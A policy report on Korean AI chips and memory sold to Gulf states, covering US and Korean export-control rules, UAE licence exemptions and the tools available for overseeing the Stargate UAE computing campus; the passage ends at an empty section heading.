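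The designers say that too few customers have used their chips at scale. At a parliamentary debate in September, an executive at the designer DeepX said that large foreign customers ask for quality guarantees of 3 to 10 years, and that an early trial abroad can cost several hundred million won (a few hundred thousand dollars). The head of HyperAccel, another designer, warned that making a prototype is very different from supplying 10,000 chips every month. 권 (2026) reported the debate in *"엔비디아 독주 뚫으려면 국내서 먼저 써야"*.

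### Whether Gulf money can buy supply

South Korea's new factories will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Gulf funds have a lot of money to invest. A fund that paid for part of a memory factory could ask for a guaranteed share of its output, much as SK hynix's customers now leave deposits. SK hynix has, in principle, some room for such a deal. 박 (2026) reported in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 물량 사실상 완판"* that the company intends to keep the capacity outside its long-term agreements flexible so that it can respond to the market.

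But SK hynix does not need the money. It plans to return about 100 trillion won ($75 billion) to its shareholders for 2026, more than twice the UAE's $30 billion pledge to South Korea. Six weeks of its recent operating profit would cover the pledge. It can therefore choose partners that also bring large, steady orders, and Nvidia's are far larger than any Gulf buyer's.

A reserved supply of memory would also be of limited use by itself, because its Gulf owner would still need processors from Nvidia, packaging from TSMC and, for most accelerators, American permission. The owner could offer Nvidia the memory in return for earlier deliveries, and Nvidia might agree if only memory were holding up production. But no such arrangement is publicly known, and Nvidia's partnership with SK hynix gives it less reason to want one.

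Timing is another difficulty. A new factory takes years to build and equip, so money committed now might not produce memory until around 2030, when SK hynix thinks the shortage could end. Memory prices have often collapsed after a wave of factory construction. Owning factories may not be enough either, as Abu Dhabi found with GlobalFoundries.

Gulf investors have not joined the latest round of foreign investment in South Korea either. In November, seven foreign companies pledged a record $2 billion at the country's annual investment summit, for projects including chip materials, packaging and data centres. The companies came from Europe, the United States, Japan and Singapore (Lee, 2026, *Korea draws record $2 bil. foreign investment pledges in AI, semiconductors*).

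Chip designers are a better match for Gulf investors because they are small and need customers as well as capital. But they can also raise money elsewhere, as Rebellions did in March when South Korea's state growth fund agreed to invest 250 billion won (about $190 million) in it. A foreign takeover of the company could require government approval if its technology counts as strategic. The most realistic deal is therefore a minority stake combined with a firm order.

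An order of 5,000 RNGD cards would take at least a tenth of FuriosaAI's planned output for 2027, enough to make a Gulf buyer an important customer. It would also give FuriosaAI the large foreign installation that Korean designers say they lack. The buyer would get equipment that draws about 2 megawatts and has as much arithmetic capacity as seven GB300 racks.

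## 2026: which export rules apply to Korean chips in the Gulf

A Korean company that sells a powerful AI chip to a Gulf buyer often needs a licence from the American government, even if it designed and made the chip entirely in Asia. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own to the UAE usually doesn't need one. South Korea's own export law rarely stops either kind of sale. The American rules changed twice in the second half of 2026, in July for the UAE and in November for data centres with Chinese customers, and some points are still unclear.

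### How American law applies to a Korean factory

The foreign direct product rule can extend American export law to goods made abroad. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* separates the question of whether American law applies to a foreign-made item from whether a particular sale of that item needs a licence. An exporter of AI chips or memory stacks from South Korea or Taiwan would need to consider both.

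1. **Classify the product.** The version of the rule for advanced computing covers AI chips above set performance levels, computers that contain them, and HBM.
2. **Look at how the factory made it.** The rule applies if the product comes directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose main equipment does. Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC all use American machines, so nearly every advanced chip meets this condition.
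3. **Check the destination.** This version of the rule covers every country. BIS kept that worldwide scope in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
4. **Decide whether this sale needs a licence.** The answer depends on the chip's class, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.
5. **Look for an exception.** BIS exempts some sales that would otherwise need a licence.

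Many sales pass the first three steps and still need no licence. SK hynix, for example, can send HBM to TSMC in Taiwan without asking BIS. But if Rebellions wants to ship a controlled chip from South Korea to Riyadh, it has to apply to BIS itself. It has good reason to comply, because BIS could cut it off from American chip-design software. Samsung and SK hynix have even more to lose, since they need American permission to supply equipment to their factories in China.

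### Which chips are powerful enough

BIS measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), the same unit that the abandoned AI Diffusion rule used for its country caps, and by how tightly the designer has packed that performance:

**performance density = TPP ÷ processor area in square millimetres**

A data-centre chip belongs to the most tightly controlled class if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The density test makes it harder to avoid the rules by buying many small chips instead of a few large ones. A lower class covers some chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density below 5.92.

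| Chip | 8-bit operations each second | TPP | Likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebellions Atom | 128 trillion | 1,024 | Below both classes |
| FuriosaAI RNGD | 512 trillion | 4,096 | Top class, because of its density |
| Rebellions Rebel100 | 2,000 trillion | 16,000 | Top class |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,980 trillion | 15,800 | Top class |
| Nvidia GB300 | 5,000 trillion | 40,000–60,000 | Top class |

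RNGD is the chip closest to the boundary between classes. Its processor has an area of about 650 square millimetres, so its density is 4,096 ÷ 650, or about 6.3. With an area of 692 square millimetres or more, the same chip would fall into the lower class. Because the class depends on the exact area, a careful buyer would ask FuriosaAI for a formal classification.

In December 2024, BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* set a separate threshold for HBM, controlling stacks that move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of area. The stacks in a GB300 move about 8 or 9. The controls cover foreign-made HBM through the foreign direct product rule, according to Thompson Hine's *BIS Seeks to Further Strengthen Export Controls Targeting China's Advanced Semiconductor Industry*, but their main target is memory going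 to China.

Chip factories can't always tell what a customer's design will do. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires them to presume that an advanced processor belongs to the top class until someone shows otherwise. One way to overcome this presumption is for the designer to obtain approved status, for which BIS (2026) has set an application deadline of 31 December 2026. This could help designers of small Korean chips, but it doesn't help with Rebel100, which belongs to the top class anyway.

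### American policy since the Diffusion rule

The Diffusion rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months after BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. A decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added to the confusion, though the office can't force BIS to enforce it, as Holland & Knight (2026) explained.

BIS meanwhile made a narrower change in January 2026, when it began to consider sales of some older accelerators to China case by case under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). In May, BIS reminded exporters in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that advanced chips need a licence if the buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. The controls therefore apply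 to Alibaba's data centres in Dubai and Riyadh.

The July rule was more important for Abu Dhabi. It put the UAE in a favoured group of countries that includes Japan and South Korea, as Hawkins (2026), in *Commerce loosens export curbs on UAE, teeing up more high-tech sales*, reported. For AI chips, the UAE's position is still much weaker than South Korea's. Most data-centre owners in South Korea can buy Nvidia's best accelerators without a licence, while in the UAE only approved recipients can. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists three groups:

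- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Any other company in the UAE needs a licence or a place on the list. The commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on a request to join the list, after consulting the secretary of state and the national security adviser. BIS intends to review licence applications involving MGX favourably. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) criticises press reports that suggested the change ended licensing generally.

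G42 gained a great deal from the July rule, which sets no limit on the number of chips. Its November 2025 authorisation allowed the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. But G42 and Core42 will have to apply for approval again if they do not "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, and the rule does not define that phrase. G42 might move its legal headquarters, put its cloud business under an American parent or apply for approval again, and each choice would raise different questions about who controls the computers.

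BIS finally rescinded the Diffusion rule through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. The new text uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, where older rules use AI. It has no country caps and mainly addresses Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang. BIS's press release attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council rather than to BIS itself (BIS (2026)).

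Since 2009 BIS had held that a company which rents out computing power is not exporting anything, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The new rule gets round this by putting a condition on the chips. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another place under an American arms embargo. In GB300s, that is:

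**12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200 chips**

**12,000,000 ÷ 40,000 = 300 chips**

Three or four racks are therefore enough to reach the limit, and the first phase at Abu Dhabi could hold more than a thousand. A data-centre owner also needs a licence if it starts serving such customers after the chips arrive. Owners already serving them have until 17 February 2027 to get one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, and BIS will judge other applications case by case.

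Spreading the UAE–US AI Campus across several sites, as planned, would not avoid the limit on computing power. BIS adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites that share work and data as a single system. To keep each site below the limit, an Emirati operator would have to run the sites separately, which would defeat much of the purpose of connecting them.

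The November rule also leaves it unclear whether exporters still need a licence to send top-class chips to unapproved buyers in the UAE. In July, BIS relied on the Diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement to control these exports. It has now withdrawn that requirement, and its summary of the new rule does not mention the UAE. But the summary describes the new controls as additions to the current ones, so BIS probably means to keep the July arrangement. Exporters would be unwise to assume otherwise without written advice from BIS. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, and BIS may amend the rule after that.

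### South Korea's own controls

South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export "strategic goods", items with both military and civilian uses. The industry ministry runs the system and publishes the list. Exporters can classify their own products or ask a government agency, the Korean Security Agency of Trade and Industry, for a ruling. The law divides destinations into two groups, and exports to the UAE require more paperwork than exports to Japan or the United States. Exporting listed goods without a permit can bring up to five years in prison or a fine of three times their value.

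The Korean list mostly follows agreements among groups of exporting countries. The main one for electronics is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has no entry for HBM and no TPP limit. Its limit for computers is based on their speed at high-precision arithmetic, the kind scientists use to simulate weather or explosions. NPUs do low-precision arithmetic, so even a very fast one can fall outside the Korean list. A server might still need a permit because of its encryption equipment, so the exporter has to classify the whole machine, not just the chip.

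A catch-all rule also requires a permit for unlisted goods if the exporter knows or suspects that the buyer will use them for weapons. This could apply to chips for a missile laboratory but would not normally affect sales to a commercial cloud company. South Korea can also add its own controls, as it did for exports to Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

Korea protects know-how more strictly than finished goods. A separate law lists "national core technologies", including the design and stacking of advanced memory. A company needs approval to send such technology abroad if public research money helped pay for it, and otherwise has to report the transfer. Samsung could therefore sell HBM stacks to Abu Dhabi more easily than it could teach an Emirati company to make them.

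### Three sales, worked through

| Sale | American licence | Korean permit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia racks with Korean HBM, to approved recipients in Abu Dhabi | No | No |
| The same racks, to anyone else in the UAE | Yes | No |
| HBM alone, from South Korea to the UAE | Usually no | Usually no |
| RNGD or Rebel100 chips, to G42 or Core42 | No, until 6 April 2027 | Probably no |
| The same chips, to another Emirati or Saudi cloud company | Yes | Probably no |

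The Korean memory in the Nvidia racks does not require an additional American licence. Once TSMC has mounted the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) classifies the accelerator by its processing power. South Korea can control the HBM only when it is exported to Taiwan, and HBM is not on South Korea's export control list.

Stargate UAE may not qualify for the July exemption, which applies only if the final recipient and every end user have approval. G42, OpenAI and Oracle have it, but Khazna, which is building the site, is not on the list of approved companies. The list covers all subsidiaries of the American companies, but G42's entry names only one, G42 Cloud Technology. Khazna might need its own approval if it takes delivery of the chips and owns them, but may not if it only provides the building.

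It is also unclear whether "every end user" includes a cloud company's customers. They probably don't count, because American rules define an end user as someone who receives and uses the exported item, and cloud customers never receive the chips. The exemption would be almost useless if it had to account for each company that rents a few accelerators for an afternoon. Under the November rule, however, customers do count if they have Chinese headquarters and rent enough computing power.

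High-bandwidth memory (HBM) shipped alone is subject to American law, but the licence requirement for the UAE covers the two classes of processor and not HBM. The new rule on data centres also leaves out HBM. A shipment of HBM alone to an ordinary Emirati buyer therefore needs no American licence. If that buyer later sent the HBM to China, the buyer would need a licence and would be unlikely to get one.

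It is less clear whether a sale to the Emirati branch of a Chinese company needs a licence. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) counts everything in the chip category as an "advanced computing item", which on a literal reading includes HBM, but its examples are all processors or products containing them. A Korean seller should assume that it needs a licence until BIS says otherwise.

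Companies have little legitimate reason to make such a shipment anyway. No Gulf company can mount HBM on a processor, so a large order from a trader in Dubai would be a warning sign that the memory was going elsewhere. Emirati funds could still buy a reserved share of memory and have it delivered to TSMC without it passing through the Gulf.

The foreign direct product rule can apply to Korean-designed NPUs even when they are made outside the United States. Samsung makes Rebel100 in South Korea and TSMC makes RNGD in Taiwan, but both factories use American equipment and both chips appear to belong to the top class. Rebellions could sell Rebel100 to Core42 without an American licence before April 2027, but it would need one to sell the chip to Humain in Saudi Arabia, because the July rule eased the requirements only for the UAE. The data centre that Rebellions is discussing with Humain and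 STC therefore depends on a licence from BIS, although neither the seller nor the buyers are American.

Selling the older Atom chip would usually require no American licence, since its TPP is too low. If the racks that Rebellions delivered to Aramco contain Atoms, BIS probably had no part in the deal. The designers have not said which of their Gulf sales or trials needed a licence.

Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to the Gulf are also subject to Taiwan's export rules. South Korean law could still apply to the designer as a broker if the chips were strategic goods, which is unlikely for the reasons above.

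The American rules would also affect a data centre run jointly by Korean and Emirati companies, which the two countries' presidents proposed in 2025. No Korean company is on the UAE list. If SK Telecom or Naver operated top-class chips there, it would need a licence or approval by name, even if G42 owned the building. Approval is supposed to take about five weeks. The two governments would benefit from settling this before they choose a site.

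### Bills, export packages and Pax Silica

Bills in Congress would go further than BIS. The Chip Security Act would require sellers to equip advanced chips with a way to confirm their location after export. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS directly regulate the use of controlled chips over a network. BIS now regulates some of this use through its controls on the chips themselves, but Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about existing data centres "contestable". A clear law would be harder for a cloud company to challenge in court and for a later administration to drop.

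The United States also has a policy to encourage exports. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for selling complete AI systems abroad. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models, security and applications for particular countries, and the government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The companies must still follow the export rules and obtain any licences they require. Any package built on Nvidia's accelerators would contain Korean memory. It is less clear whether a package could include Korean NPUs, since the programme aims to spread American technology.

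Pax Silica, the American-led group on AI supply chains, includes both Gulf and East Asian countries. South Korea and Japan were among the first to sign its declaration in December 2025, along with Australia, Britain, Israel and Singapore. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026 and India in February. Taiwan took part in the first meeting but did not sign.

Members promise to cooperate on minerals, energy, chipmaking and computing, depend less on unreliable suppliers, and keep sensitive technology away from countries of concern. The declaration is a political statement and binds them to very little. It includes no common list of controlled goods, no penalties and no right for members to buy American chips. The UAE gained better access six months after signing, through the BIS rule, which cites defence ties, investment and Emirati export controls as reasons.

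### Do the partnerships get round the controls?

The foreign direct product rule mostly prevents a Gulf state from turning to South Korea for powerful chips that the United States would not sell it.

The rules leave a gap for weaker chips, because BIS judges processors one at a time. Even a very large data centre full of Atoms would contain no controlled processor. It would take about 15 Atoms to match the TPP of one H100, and far more to do the same work, since each chip has much less memory and has to exchange data with the others. Such a site could run small models cheaply enough but would be very poorly suited to training a leading one, so the gap probably does little damage for now.

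The gap in the rules for HBM is more worrying. Chinese chipmakers badly want foreign HBM, the stacks are small and valuable, and the first sale to an Emirati trader usually needs no licence. Growing trade between South Korea and the Gulf would make it easier to hide smuggled HBM among legitimate shipments, though a government-backed partnership is itself an unlikely route for smuggling because so many officials are watching it. South Korea could reduce the risk by requiring a permit for HBM sold to anyone other than a known packaging company, which would place little burden on honest sellers.

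The United States made the largest recent relaxation of export rules. BIS expects the July rule to save exporters about 50 licence applications a year. That is a small number, but one application can cover thousands of chips, and officials can no longer examine each of those deals beforehand. The United States has replaced some of its checks on sales with trust in a short list of companies. This has changed the Gulf's access to chips far more than any Korean partnership has.

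### Do they recruit new enforcers?

Some supporters argue that the deals bring more countries into enforcing export controls. The UAE is the best example. BIS justified the July rule partly by citing the Emirati system for controlling strategic trade, and it keeps an export control officer in the country. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status. The Emirati government spent years gaining better access, so it has a strong reason to avoid losing it.

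BIS has also offered exemptions to countries that pass matching laws. A 2024 rule on quantum computers and chipmaking tools created a licence exception for "implemented export controls", as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* reports. A similar offer for AI chips would give South Korea a reason to add the American limits to its own export control list.

So far the partnerships have done more to make companies obey American rules than to make governments adopt them. Rebellions has to check who owns its customers, and G42 has to watch who rents its computers, because BIS could punish either. South Korea has no equivalent limit on AI chips. If the United States dropped its controls, Korean law would let Rebellions sell Rebel100 to almost any commercial buyer in the Gulf, and Korean officials would have little power to ask how the buyer planned to use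 it.

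## Who can oversee a large foreign-built computing site

An Emirati company is building Stargate UAE, two American companies are due to operate it, and its American-designed chips contain Korean memory. Each party can see and stop only part of what happens at the site. The UAE could shut it down but may know little about what the chips are computing. OpenAI can see how people use its own models but doesn't control the power supply. Korean suppliers can see and stop very little, and no independent body is known to have a right to inspect the site.

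### Who can see what, and who can stop it

The partners have not published their contracts, so the table combines what is public about Stargate UAE with the powers that each kind of company or government usually has.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | Contract or law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state: the UAE | Imports, building plans, electricity use | Almost everything, by cutting power, refusing permits or seizing equipment | Emirati law |
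| Builder and landlord: G42, through Khazna | Power use, heat, who enters | Entry, power and cooling | Ownership, leases |
| Operators: OpenAI and Oracle | Which accounts use which chips, and for how long | Accounts and individual jobs | Operating contract, American law |
| Cloud tenant: any company that rents chips | Its own work | Its own work and payments | Rental contract |
| Model developer: OpenAI | Questions and answers on its own service | Users' accounts, access to new models | Terms of use |
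| Chip vendor: Nvidia | Deliveries, faults, requests for support | New chips, spare parts, software updates | Sales and support contracts |
| Licensing government: the United States | Export records, companies' reports | Later shipments, approvals, the work of American companies | Export law |
| Investors | Accounts, board papers | Decisions over which they have a veto | Shareholder agreement |
| Korean suppliers | The condition of equipment they maintain | Maintenance, later deliveries | Supply contract |

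OpenAI may fill three of these roles at once. Epoch AI lists it as the user of the chips, which G42 probably owns. If OpenAI does fill all three roles, perhaps nobody outside OpenAI and Oracle would know the purpose of a large training run. Khazna could probably tell that a run was under way, because training keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and their power use rises and falls together, but it couldn't tell from power use what the model was learning.

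The American government can partly oversee the site through its operators. Under the 2018 CLOUD Act, it can order American companies to hand over data they control, even data stored abroad. It also kept some control over dangerous uses when it eased chip sales to the UAE in July 2026. According to the Federal Register notice, an approved buyer may still need a licence if the intended use or user is restricted, as with work on nuclear weapons.

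Operators can cut off a customer's services without reading its files. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after press reports of mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records rather than the customer's data. But it acted only after the press reports, so an operator that can stop a use may still fail to notice it.

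### What a share or a supply contract adds

A small shareholder usually receives information about a company's finances but not about its computing. A larger investor can negotiate a board seat, a right to audits or a veto over particular decisions. Microsoft's president sits on G42's board, for example, but a separate agreement between the two companies sets out the duties on security and responsible AI. Directors also normally have to keep board papers confidential, so they can't simply pass them to a government.

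No Korean company is known to own any part of the Abu Dhabi campus. If one took a stake similar to KEPCO's 18% stake in Barakah, it could ask for a yearly audit by an outside firm and a veto over military customers or the resale of chips. It would need to secure these rights before investing, because it would have much less bargaining power afterwards.

A supply contract can forbid certain uses and let the supplier withdraw its services after a breach, but the supplier first has to detect the breach. A Korean battery maker that monitored its equipment remotely might be able to recognise a training run from the site's power use, though a careful owner might refuse the remote connection. An NPU designer would have more influence, since its customer would need software updates to run new models. Samsung and SK hynix have almost no influence, because they sell their memory to Nvidia and have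 no contract with the site.

### G42's own security system

G42 plans to run its American chips inside what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment. It says this secure computing system, developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments, controls entry and logins, screens staff, records activity and keeps regulated equipment separate. Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador in Washington, wrote in May 2025 that there would also be regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments". No audit results are public, although the system was running by March 2026, according to a State Department statement in Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026).

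G42 says its controls align with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the American standards agency. This is a looser claim than certification. The abandoned AI Diffusion rule would have required FedRAMP High, under which an outside assessor tests a cloud service against about 400 controls from the same catalogue.

In February 2026 G42 announced a more ambitious plan to build a "common operating picture", a continuous record of where each American chip is, who controls it and whether its use is authorised (The Circuit, *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*, 2026). It also plans to track computing work cryptographically at "token level". G42 has not explained that phrase. If it refers to the word fragments that language models process and generate, the records could be very detailed, and customers would want to know who could read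 them.

Jacob Helberg, an American undersecretary of state, said the approach could be "unprecedented", The Circuit reported. A month later, G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it, according to Bloomberg Government, and G42 is not known to have finished it. The plan's main weakness is that G42 would collect the evidence about its own conduct. American officials could rely on that evidence much more if they received data directly from the chips or could test samples themselves.

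The July rule also weakened the legal backing for these arrangements. BIS could previously attach security conditions to every licence, but G42 no longer needs a licence to buy chips. Just Security argued in August that the earlier limits on Chinese remote access had ended with the licences, leaving the American government with less visibility and legal authority. The November rule on Chinese customers restored part of what was lost, but it is not known to require the audits that Al Otaiba described.

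G42 still has a reason to keep its system running, because its approval is due to expire in April 2027. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would bring the company more directly under American law. In Saudi Arabia, Humain still needs licences, so BIS can continue to set conditions for it.

The United States and the UAE were slow to start their joint oversight. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation*, announced in May 2025, promised a working group within 30 days to carry out and monitor the partnership. The group first met on 26 March 2026, according to The National's *US-UAE AI working group's first meeting 'deepens alignment'* (2026). G42 received its first large authorisation in the ten months between, though officials may have been working together informally.

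### Tools for checking a site

| Tool | What it can show | Main weakness | Status in the Gulf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | Who rents the chips | Front companies and resellers | Promised for the Abu Dhabi campus; American rules make checks for Chinese customers necessary in practice |
| Access logs | Which account used which chips, and when | The operator could alter them | Part of G42's system |
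| Reports of large training runs | That a developer is training a powerful model | Depends on honest reporting | No known duty in the UAE or Saudi Arabia |
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are there | Needs the host's consent | Audits promised, no results published |
| Chip-location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Can't show who is using it | G42 plans them; no known duty |

**Identity checks** usually cover a customer's registration, owners and payment details. They catch careless customers but can miss a well-prepared front company. They also miss anyone who rents from the customer, unless the cloud company requires its customers to run the same checks on their own renters.

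**Access logs** would let an operator estimate the size of a training run without reading the model or its data. It would multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they put to useful work, and the time. Suppose the first phase holds 81,000 GB300 accelerators, each able to perform 5,000 trillion operations a second, and gets useful work from 35% of that capacity. A run of 10²⁶ operations, a common legal threshold for powerful models, would take:

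**10²⁶ ÷ (81,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35) ≈ 705,000 seconds, or about 8 days**

A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above this size, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A customer could try to hide a run by spreading it over several accounts, but the operator would probably notice because the chips would have to exchange large amounts of data.

**Chip-location checks** use the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. The time this takes sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

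**maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A server can check a chip's location by timing its reply. If the reply arrives within 2 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 200 kilometres away, given the speed of light in optical fibre. A chip in Beijing, almost 6,000 kilometres from Abu Dhabi, would need nearly 60 milliseconds to reply to a server there. Network congestion can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. Nvidia developed optional location software in 2025, and a bill in Congress would make location checks compulsory. These checks would help against smuggling, but they would not stop a company in Beijing from renting a chip in Abu Dhabi.

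Policy work on these tools is still under way. Alvarez & Marsal's *Verifying the Stack* (2026) followed a meeting in Washington in June, where about 100 specialists discussed how to spread American AI abroad without letting adversaries exploit it.

The UAE already accepts international inspection of its Barakah nuclear plant, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has a legal right to visit and account for the fuel. Al Otaiba cited the "strict safeguards" on nuclear energy as evidence that the UAE can protect American technology. No treaty provides for similar visits to count AI accelerators.

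An inspector would not have to check every chip. If 1,000 of 81,000 were missing, looking for 240 randomly chosen serial numbers would probably be enough to find a gap:

**1 − (1 − 1,000 ÷ 81,000)²⁴⁰ ≈ 95%**

*The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) describes a dispersed network of smaller, hardened sites. Oversight would take longer if the UAE goes ahead with this network, and underground sites would also be harder to watch by satellite. Even the latest high-resolution image of the present campus that Epoch AI lists is from November 2025, a year before its page was last updated.

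### What Emirati and Korean law require

The UAE had not passed a general AI law by the end of 2025. Its 2024 AI charter sets out principles such as safety and human oversight but is not a statute. A 2021 data-protection law covers many companies that handle personal information but exempts government data and security agencies. Another 2021 law requires permits for trade in sensitive goods, so the UAE can act against anyone who tries to re-export controlled chips. No published Emirati rule is known to require a data-centre owner to report a large training run, test a model for dangerous abilities or admit independent inspectors.

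The Emirati government could probably get much of this information from G42 by asking. In 2025 G42's chairman, the national security adviser Sheikh Tahnoon, also chaired the council that sets Abu Dhabi's AI policy. This gives the state a great deal of influence over the site, but it also means that the company's chairman helps make the rules the company must follow.

South Korea has a more detailed law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers three areas, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026).

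- **High-performance AI** means systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations in total, as Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains. Their developers have to identify and reduce risks and prepare for safety incidents.
- **High-impact AI** is used in sensitive areas. Its operators have to explain its results, protect users, allow for human intervention and keep records of their safety measures.
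- **Generative AI** produces text, images and other content. Companies have to tell people that AI made it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to companies that offer AI in South Korea, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It regulates AI systems and services, not the buildings that house the computers. A powerful model used in a sensitive area can fall under two sets of duties, according to Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. If OpenAI trained a model above the Act's threshold in Abu Dhabi and offered it to Koreans, the safety duties would probably apply to that model. They would not apply to a Korean company that supplied the site's batteries, or to services that only Emiratis used. The Act also exempts AI used only for national defence or security.

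IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* criticises the law for giving little detail on which companies in the supply chain must meet each requirement, though a later decree and guidelines add some. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $22,000), according to KoreaTechDesk, less than half the cost of one installed GB300. Fines are not due to begin until January 2027, but AlgeriaTech reports that the science ministry can already demand data, investigate on site and suspend unsafe services. A suspension would matter far more to OpenAI than a fine. However, Korean officials would need Emirati permission to investigate in Abu Dhabi.

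South Korea and the UAE could agree on such visits in the AI governance dialogue their presidents promised in November 2025. More than a year later, no meetings or publications from that dialogue are known.

### Military use and surveillance

The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced AI chips without a licence and removes some American restrictions on exports for Emirati missile and drone projects. The licence exemption doesn't cover state-owned companies or government contractors, so the state arms maker EDGE would still need approval or a licence to buy the chips itself. Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026) notes that the exemption explicitly recognises the UAE's role in the conflict with Iran.

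American officials have therefore accepted that the Emirati military will use these chips, but there is no public evidence of military work at Stargate UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* lists government, energy, healthcare, education and transport as uses. "Government" could include police work, which the announcement does not rule out.

Concern about surveillance has some basis in G42's history. In 2019, press reports said that American officials believed ToTok, an Emirati messaging app, was a government spying tool. The app's makers denied it. Company records linked the app to G42. This history is a reason to want an outside check on G42's new computers, though it does not show how the company will use them.

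Better oversight of the Stargate UAE campus would not prevent surveillance elsewhere, because a police force can search faces or phone records with a few racks of servers in an ordinary government data centre. The campus's much larger capacity matters more for training powerful models and applying them to huge numbers of recordings or messages.

### Who controls data centres around the world

Several governments want data centres at home because they expect to control what is on their own territory. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by identifying the companies that run data centres outside the United States. They looked for projects in 193 countries using an AI search tool, ordinary searches and industry databases, and checked the entries by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with recorded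 investment of $360 billion.

| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook", because a government can make demands of its own companies even when they work abroad. They combined their result with an estimate that the United States hosts 54% of the world's computing capacity:

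**0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76**

American law might therefore apply to 76% of global capacity, because of either where the computers are or who operates them. This estimate is very rough because it uses investment as a measure of computing power, and the 54% comes from a count of the largest cloud companies' data centres rather than of all computers. It also assumes that American companies run none of the projects without a known operator. If the unidentified operators resembled the known ones, the total would be close to 90%. But Chinese data centres are probably underrepresented, which would make 76% too high.

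Richardson and colleagues report that foreign companies operate projects accounting for about 53% of the investment outside the United States. That figure seems to count Chinese companies as foreign in China. Without Chinese companies' projects in China, the foreign share is about 49%.

The search for the dataset ended in the third quarter of 2024, before the Gulf's largest projects. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt would cost about $38 billion, more than a tenth of all the investment in the dataset. The method would probably class it as American-operated because Oracle and OpenAI will run it. That label would correctly show that American law can reach the site, but it would hide G42's ownership of the building and probably of the chips.

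*Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) distinguishes between hosting computers and controlling them. It summarises a survey of public cloud computing that divides countries into three groups. "Compute North" countries host enough computing to develop AI, "Compute South" countries can mainly run finished models, and "Compute Desert" countries have no significant AI computing. Stargate UAE would help put the UAE in the first group by location. But according to the same review, location can exaggerate a country's control, which also depends on ownership, supply chains and energy.

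### Does hosting give the UAE control?

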